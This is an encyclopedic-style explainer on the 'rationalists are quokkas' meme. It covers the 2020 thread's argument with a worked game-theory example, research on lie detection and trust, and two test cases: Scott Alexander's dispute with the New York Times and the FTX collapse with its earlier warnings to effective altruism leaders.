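# The "rationalists are quokkas" meme

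## What the 2020 thread said, and whether its argument holds

"Rationalists are quokkas" compares the rationalist community to a small Australian marsupial with little fear of people. The pseudonymous writer Zero HP Lovecraft made the comparison in a 2020 Twitter thread. "Quokka" has since come to mean a person who assumes that others are honest and is therefore easy for dishonest people to exploit.

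The rationalists are an online community interested in reasoning well and in the risks from AI. *The Motte Glossary*, a list of terms for newcomers to a forum that grew out of the community, traces them to three sites. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, Yudkowsky founded the discussion forum LessWrong in 2009, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander began the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. Members gathered on LessWrong, where, according to Asterisk's *rat traps*, they theorised about the philosophy of language and wrote short treatises on decision theory. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do the most good. Much of its early growth took place on LessWrong, and the two groups still share many members. Both took up AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm,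 well before it became mainstream.

### The animal and the author

The thread's quokka, which strolls up to a predator, is simpler than the real animal on Rottnest Island. Quokkas probably reached the island around 7,000 years ago and have had hardly any predators there since. As Goldman reported in *When Living on an Island Kills* (2016), an article for Hakai Magazine, half a million tourists now visit each year, and the quokkas are the main attraction. Trish Fleming, a wildlife biologist at Murdoch University, and a student studied how the animals cope. More than one encounter in five left the quokka showing signs of nervousness. Quokkas at tourist sites spent less time foraging in the off-season, when the visitors and their food had gone. They also mixed with one another more, which could help disease to spread. Some people have abused quokkas, but the effects Fleming measured came from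 ordinary tourism.

Zero HP Lovecraft writes horror fiction about technology. The best-known works are three novellas, "The Gig Economy" (2018), "God-Shaped Hole" (2019) and "Don't Make Me Think" (2021). Salvator Tarnmoor, the pseudonymous critic who wrote Athwart's *Dying for Love of Power*, admires the fiction but likes the Twitter account less, where the author strikes "the pose of a reactionary prophet". In Countere's interview *King of the Weird*, Zero HP Lovecraft accepted the political label "neoreactionary" with some reluctance. Neoreaction is a right-wing philosophy that prefers monarchy to democracy, and it first grew as a very small faction on LessWrong. So the thread's author was a political opponent of most rationalists but knew their vocabulary well. According to the interview, the author also follows the thread's advice. Colleagues at the author's office job hear "extremely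 politically correct jokes", and only a few trusted people know about the writing.

*The Motte Glossary* names Zero HP Lovecraft as the first to compare rationalists to quokkas. The attribution looks firm, though it rests on what forum members remember. One reader thought people had used the word earlier, but another searched an archive of Reddit posts and found no mention of quokkas on The Motte's old board or on a splinter board before the first week of July 2020. The first reader then attributed the idea to a faulty memory. Someone could still have made the joke earlier somewhere else, and the search does not establish the day of the thread. The date matters a little because Scott Alexander's dispute with the New York Times began that summer. The thread mentions a rationalist who blogs about a dangerous subject "under almost his real name", which fits Alexander, who wrote under his first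 and middle names. But the passages that people quote from the thread mention no newspaper, and there is no good ground for reading it as a reply to that dispute.

### The argument, step by step

Zero HP Lovecraft begins by arguing that most people grasp social norms by instinct, but that rationalists, who come from a pool of "mostly men", lack this instinct. They struggle with small talk because they take words literally. On this account, Yudkowsky's long series of essays, the Sequences, helps them by setting out explicit rules for decisions that other people make without thinking.

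The thread then compares rationalists to quokkas. In this comparison, rationalists never suspect that someone might be lying, just as quokkas have no idea that a visitor might want to eat them. Both get by as long as they stay on their islands, but are in trouble when a human turns up.

The argument depends on its next step, which uses the prisoner's dilemma, a favourite tool of rationalists. Each of two players can cooperate with the other or betray them. Each gains by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Zero HP Lovecraft points out that life is a long series of such games between players who remember what happened, so cooperation can be worthwhile, and names "tit for two tats" as the best strategy, which means cooperating until the other player has betrayed you twice. But Zero HP Lovecraft adds that the real world contains "one more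 strategy that the game doesn't model: lying", and that the true best strategy is to lie so well that your opponent always cooperates, and then betray them. Rationalists, according to the thread, are "REALLY easy to lie to". A baby at least tries to hold on to its candy, in the thread's comparison, while a rationalist lets go and mutters "I notice I am confused", a LessWrong catchphrase for the feeling that one of your beliefs must be false.

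Zero HP Lovecraft then argues that rationalists have lost their fear. The example is a blogger who discusses "human biodiversity", the view that socially important differences between groups, including average differences in intelligence between races, are genetic in origin. A normal person, on this account, learns from social cues that some topics are forbidden and that the right answer is the one that lets you keep your job. Zero HP Lovecraft calls the readiness to ask uncomfortable questions one of the rationalists' best traits and one of their worst. The thread ends with the claim that lying drove the arms race that produced intelligence, so humans evolved to be liars. Its remedy for being a quokka is to accept that some people really want to hurt you, that their good will is fake, and that no amount of reciprocity will change them.

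The thread has a good deal of insight but very little evidence. It also treats bluntness and gullibility as one weakness, though a person can have either without the other. A blogger who writes about race and intelligence under a thin disguise may know exactly what angry readers could do and have decided that the subject is worth the risk. A tactful person can still hand his savings to a swindler. Examples of rationalists being blunt are therefore poor evidence that they are gullible. The thread's remedy, knowing that some people always betray others, is of limited use without a way to identify those people, which the thread doesn't offer.

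The remark about game theory fits the textbook game but not the field as a whole. Economists have for decades studied "cheap talk", meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff, and repeated games in which players see each other's actions imperfectly. Those repeated-game models can be used to check how far the thread's reasoning holds.

### A worked example

Suppose a player earns 5 points for betraying a partner who cooperates, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both betray, and 0 for cooperating with a partner who betrays. These numbers are an illustration and do not appear in the thread.

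Tit for two tats can be exploited without any deception. In its usual form, the strategy retaliates only after two betrayals in a row, so a partner who alternates between betraying and cooperating never triggers retaliation. That partner averages 4 points a round, while the forgiving player averages 1.5.

Lying comes in when betrayals can go unnoticed. Take a player who uses ordinary tit for tat, which means that she copies whatever she believes her partner did in the previous round. She notices each betrayal with probability *q*, and a good liar is someone who keeps *q* low. Suppose that he betrays her in every round. After the first round, there are two possibilities each time. Either she missed his last betrayal, so she cooperates and he earns 5, or she caught it, so she retaliates and he earns 1. His average per round is

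5(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 5 − 4*q*

Honest cooperation would get him 3 a round, so constant betrayal gets him more if *q* is below one half. If she notices one betrayal in ten, he gets about 460 over 100 rounds, compared with 300 for honesty, and she gets about 10. The thread's "best strategy", in which the liar is never caught, is the extreme case where *q* is zero and he gets 500.

So far the numbers support Zero HP Lovecraft's argument, but the victim in this example is very forgiving as well as rather bad at noticing betrayals. Each time she catches him, she punishes him once and then cooperates again as soon as she misses a betrayal. If she still noticed only one betrayal in ten but stopped cooperating for good after the first one she noticed, he would score 5 in about ten rounds and 1 in about ninety. His total would be roughly 140, less than half of what he would have scored by being honest.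 Over 100 rounds, lying would then beat honesty only if she noticed fewer than about one betrayal in sixty.

This defence works only if the liar cannot move on. If he can find a new partner each time someone catches him, and the new partner has heard nothing about him, he is back to 5 in every round. Members of a community therefore have to tell one another what they have learned, and believe what they are told. The defence can also hurt honest partners. If she mistakes one honest move in a hundred for a betrayal, an honest partner's expected total drops from 300 to about 226, because an error is likely to end the relationship sooner or later.

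How a group responds to the lies it detects therefore matters as much as how suspicious its members are. A liar can do better among wary people who keep their doubts to themselves than among trusting people who compare notes and act on them.

### Are trusting people easier to fool?

The nearest evidence on whether rationalists are unusually easy to lie to comes from psychologists and communication researchers who study lie detection. None of the work below tested rationalists, but it bears on the thread's broader assumption that being trusting makes people worse at telling who is lying.

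Nearly everyone is bad at detecting lies. In a large meta-analysis published in 2006, Bond and DePaulo found that people tell lies from truths correctly 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They recognise 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies. Psychiatrists, judges and police officers do no better. This may be partly because liars show few visible signs. The philosopher Peter Graham argues in *Deception detection research* that experiments have refuted the common belief that such signs give liars away. If a quokka is someone who cannot tell when a stranger is lying, the term describes most people, including most police officers.

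The communication researcher Timothy Levine has built his truth-default theory on such findings. It holds that people presume others are honest unless something gives them a reason for doubt. In *When to believe lies*, Levine defends this habit because it lets people learn from one another and take on tasks that nobody could manage alone. If one statement in twenty is a lie, believing everything also makes a person right 95 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for someone who judges each statement with the average laboratory success rates.

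But these averages hide how much harm a single serious lie can do. *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities* also notes, citing recent studies, that a few prolific liars tell most lies. Trusting people does little harm until you meet one of these liars. Zero HP Lovecraft makes a similar point about islands, and it is the best part of the analogy.

In *Not Pollyannas*, Carter and Weber (2010) found that more trusting people were better at identifying liars. Most people would expect wary people to do better. When Carter and Weber asked 46 business students which of two equally able managers should interview job applicants at a firm with a lying problem, 39 picked the less trusting manager. Carter and Weber then filmed students in mock job interviews, having told some of them to tell at least three substantial lies and promised every interviewee an extra $20 for being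 believed. Twenty-nine other people, who had filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in others several days before, watched four honest and four dishonest interviews. The correlation between trust and success at identifying the liars was about 0.54. Trust made no significant difference to how well viewers judged the honest candidates. The less trusting viewers were just as confident in their verdicts and somewhat more willing to hire the liars.

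Carter and Weber offered two main explanations, both from the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi. People who trust others may take more social risks, get deceived, and learn from it how to spot liars. Or people who are good at spotting liars may trust more because it is less risky for them.

This finding would be a good answer to the thread if it were solid, but 29 viewers and eight videos are weak evidence for such a surprising result. *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, by Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), did not reproduce it. According to *Not Pollyannas*, the original study's entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, trust predicted neither accuracy nor "truth bias", the tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest. In 2026, Markowitz tested a related idea and found no link between lie detection and the belief that the world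 is just, either in a group of 176 students or in one of 352 members of the public (FORRT, *Catching the liar as a matter of justice*).

Researchers do not quite agree on whether trusting people have a stronger truth bias. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) describe recent replication work as showing that trusting people are more inclined to believe, but are no more or less accurate overall. Trust did not predict belief in any of their own three studies, which had 679 participants in all. In the first, people in Britain judged 37 doubtful statements, such as the claim that alcohol lowers core body temperature. In the second, the same statements appeared in speech bubbles as the words of other participants, and people chose between "telling me the truth" and "lying to me". In the third, Americans played jurors and judged ten pieces of witness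 testimony. In all three studies, however, more trusting participants expected a smaller share of people to lie, with a correlation of around −0.5.

Making people more suspicious does not reliably help either. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reviews experiments in which suspicion consistently made people less inclined to believe. Several studies found little or no effect on accuracy, while others found that suspicious people caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths. In the terms of the worked example, suspicion raises both *q* and the rate of false alarms.

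All this counts against the thread's picture of a wary majority who see through liars and a trusting minority who do not. It settles less about rationalists, because the experiments mostly concern strangers, single statements and small stakes, whereas the people who do the most damage to a community have usually spent years earning its confidence. Zero HP Lovecraft's charge is also that a certain kind of literal-minded person never considers deceit as an explanation, even when things stop making sense. That goes beyond a high score on a trust questionnaire, and nobody has tested it in a laboratory.

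### How "quokka" became a common word

The word caught on among the people it described. By October 2020 there was a Reddit board called QuokkaFightClub, and The Motte now has two glossaries with an entry for the term. *The Motte Glossary* stays close to the thread's meaning, saying that some people compare rationalists to quokkas because they believe rationalists are "too trusting or naive". *A Working Glossary*, which a forum member compiled from months of notes on unfamiliar words, defines the term more loosely. The compiler at first admitted knowing only that a quokka was a small marsupial, and asked for help. After another user explained the term's origin, the compiler defined it as a gentle, innocent and slightly nerdy person who wants to discuss things in good faith.

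That meaning is wider than the original, and another entry in the same list shows how it widened. A user named gattsuru, who contributed the entry, describes "quokka" as mainly a criticism of mistake theorists, or a name they give themselves. Mistake theory is the view that disagreements are errors, which people can resolve by argument. Conflict theory is the view that they are struggles between sides with opposed interests, who can at best bargain over the spoils. But a mistake theorist can believe that most political quarrels come from error and still know that some people lie. The thread used "quokka" for someone who could not imagine deceit, while in the later usage a person can earn the name just by arguing patiently with an opponent.

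Whether "quokka" is an insult depends on who says it. Readers of the first glossary talked about the time when "we became metaphorical quokkas", and one found the thread's joke about candy sadly accurate. The second glossary uses the word less kindly, in a sample sentence about a "bunch of quokkas" who bring up EA and Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, every two days. The compiler at first told readers that the word was not pejorative, but later added the correction "Maybe it is."

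## Scott Alexander and the New York Times, 2020 to 2024

Scott Alexander's dispute with the New York Times became the standard example of a quokka meeting a predator. In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the paper, was working on a story about Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. He told Alexander the story would be mostly positive, because the blog had a following in the technology industry and had anticipated parts of the coronavirus pandemic. He also said he had discovered Alexander's surname and would print it. "It probably would have been a very nice article," Alexander (2020) wrote in the post that replaced the blog on 22 June.

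Alexander had long had a reason to keep his surname off his blog. In *Still Alive*, his January 2021 return post, he explained that he had blogged under his full name in the early 2010s. An interviewer for a psychiatry job found the blog and asked whether it made him irresponsible, and he failed to get any training position that year. He deleted the blog, started again without his surname and found a job the next year. Psychiatrists also try to keep their private lives from their patients.

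Before Metz could ask any questions, Alexander asked whether the article would include his full name. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon that week that Metz had consulted his editor and said the paper couldn't publish the piece without it. Alexander then took down all 1,557 posts. About 513,000 people read his explanation, between 7,500 and 8,000 signed a petition asking the Times to leave his name out, and many readers cancelled their subscriptions. No article appeared that year. Alexander left his job, set up his own practice and moved to the newsletter platform Substack, where he published his full name.

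Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February 2021 and was much less friendly than the one he had described. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, a political scientist "who proposed a link between race and I.Q.". In the next sentence, he wrote that Alexander had elsewhere noted Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Alexander replied in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had agreed with Murray on a different point, that telling poor people to learn to code does not solve poverty and that a guaranteed income would be better. He believed that the *Times* had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest.

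### Who was fooled, and about what

One commenter under *The Motte Glossary* wrote that Alexander "got taken in like the biggest sucker ever". The commenter then invented a message in which Alexander tells his readers about a "really sweet and engaged" reporter with whom he has discussed his petition supporting Steve Hsu, a physicist whom critics had accused of racism. A blogger reported in *The Tragedy of the Cancels* (2020) that some readers suspected Alexander's defence of Hsu was the real reason for the newspaper's interest in him.

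The joke gets the story wrong. The cosy interview never took place, because Alexander began by asking about his surname, the one fact that could hurt him, and Metz answered truthfully. Metz had found the surname on his own, so he had no promise to break. Alexander's friends were already suspicious. Metz's requests for interviews had set off a week of worry about a hostile article, and David Friedman, an economist who often commented on the blog, told the Washington Free Beacon that many readers feared the reporter "might be pretending to be friendly". They had prepared for malice, but the problem was what Alexander took to be an editorial rule. Alexander said he was ashamed that he "didn't really prepare" for it. The thread's remedy, accepting that some people really want to hurt you, would have made them worry more about malice, which they already feared.

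The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a better candidate for the quokka. He knew Metz from earlier stories about quantum computing. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) described spending many hours on Metz's calls and emails, and as many more urging others to talk to him. A few were furious that Aaronson had passed on their addresses. Metz had told him that the rationalists' early warnings about Covid partly drew him to the story, but then left those warnings out. Aaronson listed 14 complaints about the article and said he had given Metz the missing context for every one. He expected some people to say he had been "played for a fool", but couldn't think of anything he should have done differently. The journalist Robby Soave had criticised the newspaper in June but still expected a balanced article. In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* (2021), he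 called that expectation "a naive assumption".

Whether Metz deceived his sources depends on what he intended in June. Alexander, who heard from most of them, wrote in *Still Alive* that Metz at first asked mostly sympathetic people mostly sympathetic questions, but after the deletion turned to people who disliked Alexander and asked leading questions about bad things Alexander might have done. Alexander's contacts in the news business suggested two explanations, and he didn't know which was right. Metz may have interviewed friends first to make Alexander feel safe, in which case he misled them, or he may have become suspicious when Alexander erased seven years of work overnight, in which case he only changed his mind.

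The best evidence for the quokka charge is how generous Alexander remained. In June he called Metz "a basically decent person". In January, a few weeks before the article appeared, he wrote that the Times had done the right thing by dropping it and that he had no remaining quarrel with the paper. Even in February he suspected that the paper had pushed Metz into writing the article. But he also said that month that insiders had warned him to expect something as negative as possible, and that he had left his job and improved his security before he started blogging again. He gave this account after the article appeared, so hindsight may have shaped it, but the precautions were real, and he had already described them in January.

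### Metz's account

Metz gave his side in March 2024 to the rationalist blogger Zack Davis, who published the conversation as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said that once a person is influential enough to write about, the Times withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as the person being in a war zone. He said that he and his colleagues had "countless discussions" about Alexander, but that the ethics of psychiatry were Alexander's concern, "his issue, not mine". He said he had found Alexander's name in less than five minutes, and he thought a newspaper that leaves out obvious facts stops doing its job. He maintained that the sentences about Murray were true, though he allowed that people could interpret them differently, and said that a lot of the reporting behind the story did not appear in it.

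Some of this is hard to reconcile with how the Times behaved elsewhere. In a profile in February 2020, the paper had called a left-wing podcaster by his pseudonym, Virgil Texas. A pseudonymous member of Alexander's community, "bean", wrote that Metz had readily agreed to use his pseudonym in the story about Alexander. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the rules, and each gave a different explanation. Metz also told Davis that the deletion had made Alexander's influence "super clear", but Metz had already said before the deletion that he would print the name.

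Alexander worried that a patient or an employer would search for his full name and find the blog, which an article in the Times would have made easy. The five-minute search doesn't address that worry either, since it only involves a reader of the blog finding his surname.

All this suggests a bad decision, but it is weak evidence of a predator. The essayist Tanner Greer, in *The Framers and the Framed* (2021), condemned both the naming and the article, but called talk of a hit job "silly and conspiratorial". He argued that a hurried reporter who knew the community only superficially, at a paper whose editors like stories to fit a set narrative, could have written the same piece without malice. In that account, Metz resembles the tourists on Rottnest Island, who disturb the quokkas without wishing them harm. Metz did not admit in Davis's interview that he had planned a hostile article from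 the start or lied to his sources, though one commenter under the interview thought it proved both. Another commenter, who had talked to Metz in 2020, found him "kinda frustrating and pointless" but not dangerous.

### Pike's defence: Socrates knew the risk

Kenneth Pike, who teaches philosophy and law at the Florida Institute of Technology, answered the quokka comparison directly in Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021). He compared rationalists to Socrates, who called himself a gadfly and pursued the truth without regard for how people felt about it until Athens put him to death. Pike wrote that the trouble with being a gadfly is that "someone is liable to swat you". In his view, rationalists know this and embrace it, and their critics mistake this courage for innocence.

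Pike's defence is a fair reply to the thread's charge that rationalists blunder into forbidden subjects because they have lost their fear. He points out that Alexander himself had written about why people have good reason to resist revolutionary ideas, some of which get you and everyone you love killed. But this doesn't show that rationalists would notice a liar, because Pike's evidence concerns risks that people can see. Socrates, for example, knew who his accusers were and what they wanted. A woman who lends money to her unreliable brother, knowing that he may never repay it, has accepted a risk. If the borrower is a swindler posing as her brother, she hasn't accepted the risk she is taking, even if she would have calmly accepted the ordinary chance of a bad loan, because the swindler has corrupted the estimate on which she based her decision.

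Alexander doesn't fit Pike's picture very well either. He knew the danger of exposure better than most bloggers, but he never embraced it. He hid his surname for years and gave up his blog to protect it. He also misjudged the danger. He told the Washington Free Beacon that he had "assumed that the relevant rules were better than this". He was wrong about how an institution worked, and people can make that mistake without being heroic or gullible.

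His response also differed from the thread's picture of a rationalist who limply lets go of the candy. In *Still Alive* he defended the deletion with game theory, arguing that a player in a repeated game sometimes has to consider options in which both sides lose, to influence the opponent's next move. He admitted that he had handled it badly, and apologised for giving the Times so little warning that his threat must have felt like a bizarre ultimatum and for directing hundreds or thousands of emails to one editor's personal work inbox.

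### The argument under the Davis interview

Pike's defence fits Davis much better. People in Davis's circles had told him not to talk to journalists, and some had called Metz "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Davis told Metz this at the start of the interview. He said he was serious enough about free speech to risk being quoted out of context, and then spent most of the conversation criticising Metz's article.

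A commenter called trevor nevertheless quoted the quokka thread against him, while describing its narrator as "unreliable and often confused". In trevor's view, Metz could do his work only because people kept talking to him, and Davis was visibly training him to sound convincing about how people ought to form beliefs. trevor argued that a clever person can mistake a warning everyone repeats for a neglected opportunity, when there is a good reason for the warning. Even a short, harmless-seeming chat, in trevor's account, lets an interviewer watch how a person's face changes as the topic changes.

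Another commenter replied with the transcript of Metz's 2020 interview with Michael Vassar, who also talked to him at length about knowledge and evidence. The commenter argued that Metz had been bad at sounding like a rationalist then and was no better in 2024, so it was not "remotely plausible" that Davis had taught him to mimic the community. Someone else objected that a manipulator doesn't need the jargon and only has to know people's biases and how to reassure them. That is true of manipulators in general, but Metz does not seem to have reassured Davis.

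The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the more practical advice to insist on a record of every interview, preferably in text and otherwise as audio. Gwern had noticed that people who complained of invented quotations had usually spoken without a record. In the terms of the worked example above, a recording raises the chance of catching a betrayal, but it helps less against selective quotation. Metz quoted real posts in the passage about Murray, and the complaint was about what he had put side by side. If that passage deceived anyone, it deceived readers of the Times, since Alexander saw the problem at once.

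One of trevor's supporters thought the comments proved the point, because rationalists were "tying ourselves in knots" over whether Metz had strictly speaking misled anyone, while Metz had never cared. This is the looser use of "quokka", meaning someone who argues patiently with an opponent. The word doesn't fit Davis in the thread's original sense, because he had imagined being deceived and said so to Metz's face. The warnings he received also count against applying the charge to the community. In February 2021 Aaronson wrote that he would talk to Metz again, but his commenters argued him out of it. By 2024 people were warning one another about Metz by name, perhaps unfairly.

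### Whether the image flatters Alexander

Some commenters under Davis's interview had the opposite complaint, that Alexander was too guarded to be a quokka. One argued that he had spread hereditarian views on race and intelligence through many small hints that he could deny one at a time. On this view, he could hardly complain that each of Metz's examples looked weak.

These commenters relied partly on screenshots of a 2014 email, which Topher Brennan posted after Metz's article. The journalist Eric Newcomer wrote in *Weekend reading* (2021) that the screenshots showed Alexander setting out a strategy of quietly embracing reactionaries while keeping his distance in public, and suggested that he might believe in some form of "human biodiversity". Brennan told Newcomer that the screenshots were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment. Other commenters read the email as private deference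 to expert opinion, and thought that holding a view in private was very different from aligning oneself with Murray. On either reading, the writer could imagine betrayal, since he asked the recipient never to repeat what he had said, "not even in confidence", and joked about a horrible revenge.

Alexander also had powerful supporters, including the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt and Larry Sanger, a founder of Wikipedia. Various technology figures campaigned to stop giving the Times interviews. One commenter said that the community, which had turned thousands of influential people against a newspaper, had "underdog bias", the habit of thinking your own side weaker than it is. The criticism is fair up to a point, but well-connected people can be deceived too.

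People still disagree about how much harm the naming did. One commenter sided with Metz on this point, because none of the disasters Alexander feared had happened and he seemed better off on Substack. Others replied that he had avoided them by accepting losses beforehand. He gave up his job after strangers started calling his employer to get him fired, and he lost a five-digit sum in advertising and donations. By his own account he later made "a lot of money" on Substack, but he could have moved there without the threat and presumably had reasons for staying put.

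Much of the damage came from the fight over Alexander's surname. Trolls spread it because he had made it interesting by deleting his blog, and he conceded in *Still Alive* that his anonymity had made him feel safe and comfortable but probably wasn't strictly necessary. By the time the Times printed the name, he had published it himself. Nobody knows what would have happened if the Times had printed it in June 2020, in the friendly article that Metz first described.

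## The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, deceived many people, whereas nobody in the quarrel with the New York Times had clearly fallen for a lie. He promised to give away about 99 percent of his wealth and spent billions of dollars that belonged to his customers. He was the best-known effective altruist, and several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about him four years before the exchange failed.

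### From earning to give to prison

In 2013, while a student at MIT, Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre, founded a trading firm called Alameda Research and planned to donate half its profits. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), almost all the early staff were effective altruists. The first backers were also effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million in cryptocurrency.

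The partnership broke down within months. In April 2018 Mac Aulay and the rest of the management team called Bankman-Fried to a meeting, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. Colleagues had written in a planning document, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Bankman-Fried refused to leave, and the managers resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. He rebuilt Alameda with a few close allies and started FTX in the spring of 2019.

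By 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of EA's largest donors. His FTX Future Fund, which the philosopher Nick Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised without pay, gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months, and Bankman-Fried talked of giving many billions later. That November FTX collapsed because he had been using customers' deposits to pay for property, political donations, his own investments and Alameda's trading. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reported that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

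A New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence the following March. Judge Lewis Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, leaving the appeal as one of his few remaining options, according to White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. He lost the appeal on 12 June 2026, days after applying for a presidential pardon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

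### Do trusting groups have fewer predators?

A member of The Motte drew the harshest conclusion in a post called *FTX is Rationalism's Chernobyl*. The people at FTX were "EA/rationalist to the core", the poster wrote, and they "blew everything". The evidence that they were rationalists was fairly weak, consisting mainly of a blog by Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, that was full of rationalist catchphrases. The collapse is better evidence about EA than about the rationalists, though the two groups overlap enough for the criticism to apply to both.

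In the argument that followed, one commenter claimed that if rationalists are quokkas, they must be unusually prone to letting bad actors (people who use a community's trust for ends its members would reject) rise. Another replied that this didn't follow, since a community of quokkas contains fewer bad actors, so fewer should reach the top, and people notice the exception because it is rare. In this second commenter's view, the alternative is a group in which almost everyone competing for power is a bad actor.

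Both commenters could be right, since they were talking about different quantities. Suppose that 1% of the members of a trusting community are bad actors and half of those gain power, while in a wary community 10% are bad actors but only 5% of those gain power. In both communities, 0.5% of members are bad actors with power. These figures are invented, and nobody in the thread offered real ones.

A third commenter rejected the choice between quokkas and crooks, arguing that some people know their "big pot full of gold" will attract criminals, so they take precautions and don't embrace everyone who has learned their jargon. Such precautions can take little effort, such as asking who sits on a donor's board. The defender of quokkas answered that predators still "have to be introduced from outside the community", as they would on an island.

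David Chapman's 2015 essay "Geeks, MOPs, and Sociopaths" describes how such outsiders get into a subculture. In his account, a subculture starts with geeks, who are the few people creating something new and the fans who give them time and money. If the result is good, it attracts MOPs, or members of the public, who enjoy it but contribute little. The MOPs bring money and prestige, which attract sociopaths. The sociopaths copy the creators' dress and speech, befriend some of them, and sell the MOPs a simpler version of the original. Chapman's remedy is for geeks to learn some of the sociopaths' tricks.

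One objection to the model is that founders, whom it casts as innocents, can exploit people as well as anyone. Bankman-Fried joined EA as a student, long before it had billions to steal, and he made the fortune himself. Ellison and two other FTX executives, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, took part in the fraud. A community that watched only for newcomers with suspiciously good jargon would have missed all four.

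Chapman's description of the disguise fits better, because EA's good name helped Bankman-Fried to fool people outside EA. FTX advertised in EA's language, and Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that invested in FTX, published a profile that presented ethical behaviour as the company's competitive advantage. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime* (2024), published anonymously, quotes the profile as an example of how philanthropy may have won FTX investors and customers.

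### The investor defence

The best reply to the quokka charge on The Motte pointed to FTX's investors. Sequoia had put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX, had seen internal information and had a duty to its backers to avoid frauds. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and SoftBank had also invested. The commenter asked since when charities had to investigate their donors' businesses, and why nobody called the pension fund a quokka.

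Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist whose own work FTX may have partly funded, took this argument seriously in *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022) but thought it let EA off too easily. He didn't think the fraud had been obvious, since young founders, an office in the Bahamas and enormous profits were reasons to look closely but not strong evidence of anything wrong. But he argued that EA had far more at stake than a venture-capital firm, which makes many risky bets and can profit even if half of them fail. EA had only one FTX, which was probably its second-largest source of money, and it had also invested its reputation, which, unlike a shareholding, can fall below zero.

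Readers added that EA had better information than investors did. Some members had known Bankman-Fried for almost a decade, and many knew about the walkout at Alameda. They had years to ask questions, while an investor in a fashionable company may have to decide quickly.

People with more to lose have more reason to look for fraud, but they can still miss it. FTX's own employees kept much of their savings on the exchange, professional traders kept their working capital there, and most of them missed the fraud too. Kaufman himself wasn't sure that more checking would have prevented it. But some of FTX's problems were easy to discover. MacAskill (2024) wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that the company had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He thought that knowing this would have helped much more than a better collection of opinions about Bankman-Fried's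 character.

The defence also overlooks that EA's leaders did more than accept Bankman-Fried's money. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" A charity may not have to audit its donors, but vouching for one to a third party carries a separate responsibility.

### More gullible than whom?

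Critics who call rationalists "too easily duped" often don't say whom they are comparing them with or what aim they are measuring them against. When members of The Motte argued about the charge after FTX's collapse, one commenter gave examples of other people who had been fooled. Congress believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, leading technology investors put billions into the office-rental company WeWork, and billionaires buy counterfeit wine. The commenter had also known many streetwise salesmen, who are supposed to see through clever nonsense, and found that other salesmen fooled them easily.

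FTX is weak evidence that rationalists are unusually gullible, because many other people trusted it too. More than a million people lost money. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1.3 percent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds within the year. A successful crypto investor with no connection to EA told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was "a god". In *The Tragedy of SBF*, Aaronson complained of a "selective amnesia" in which all the respectable people claimed to have always known that FTX was a scam, even though they had done nothing about it and the top traders could have made fortunes from that knowledge.

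The record looks worse when measured against the community's own aims. The community promotes a method of thinking more clearly than other people, and "no worse than SoftBank" is a poor advertisement for it. Another member of The Motte compared rationalists to a man who boasts of his special-forces training but keeps losing bar fights to ordinary drunks. Gullibility also matters more in a movement that advises people where to send a tenth of their income than in a blogger people read for pleasure.

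In *My updates after FTX* (2023), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered whether he should trust the effective altruism community less about everything. He decided that judging a person's character and judging which problems matter most are different skills. A pandemic researcher's warnings would still deserve attention even if she hadn't noticed that her partner was cheating on her. But he concluded that effective altruists were worse judges of character than he had believed, and probably no better than average.

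### What the 2018 warnings show

Some effective altruists suspected Bankman-Fried, so they were not all simply unable to imagine being deceived. Half of his first company walked out on him, and its managers wrote down that he lied. TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder. In an email that TIME saw, one person said that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

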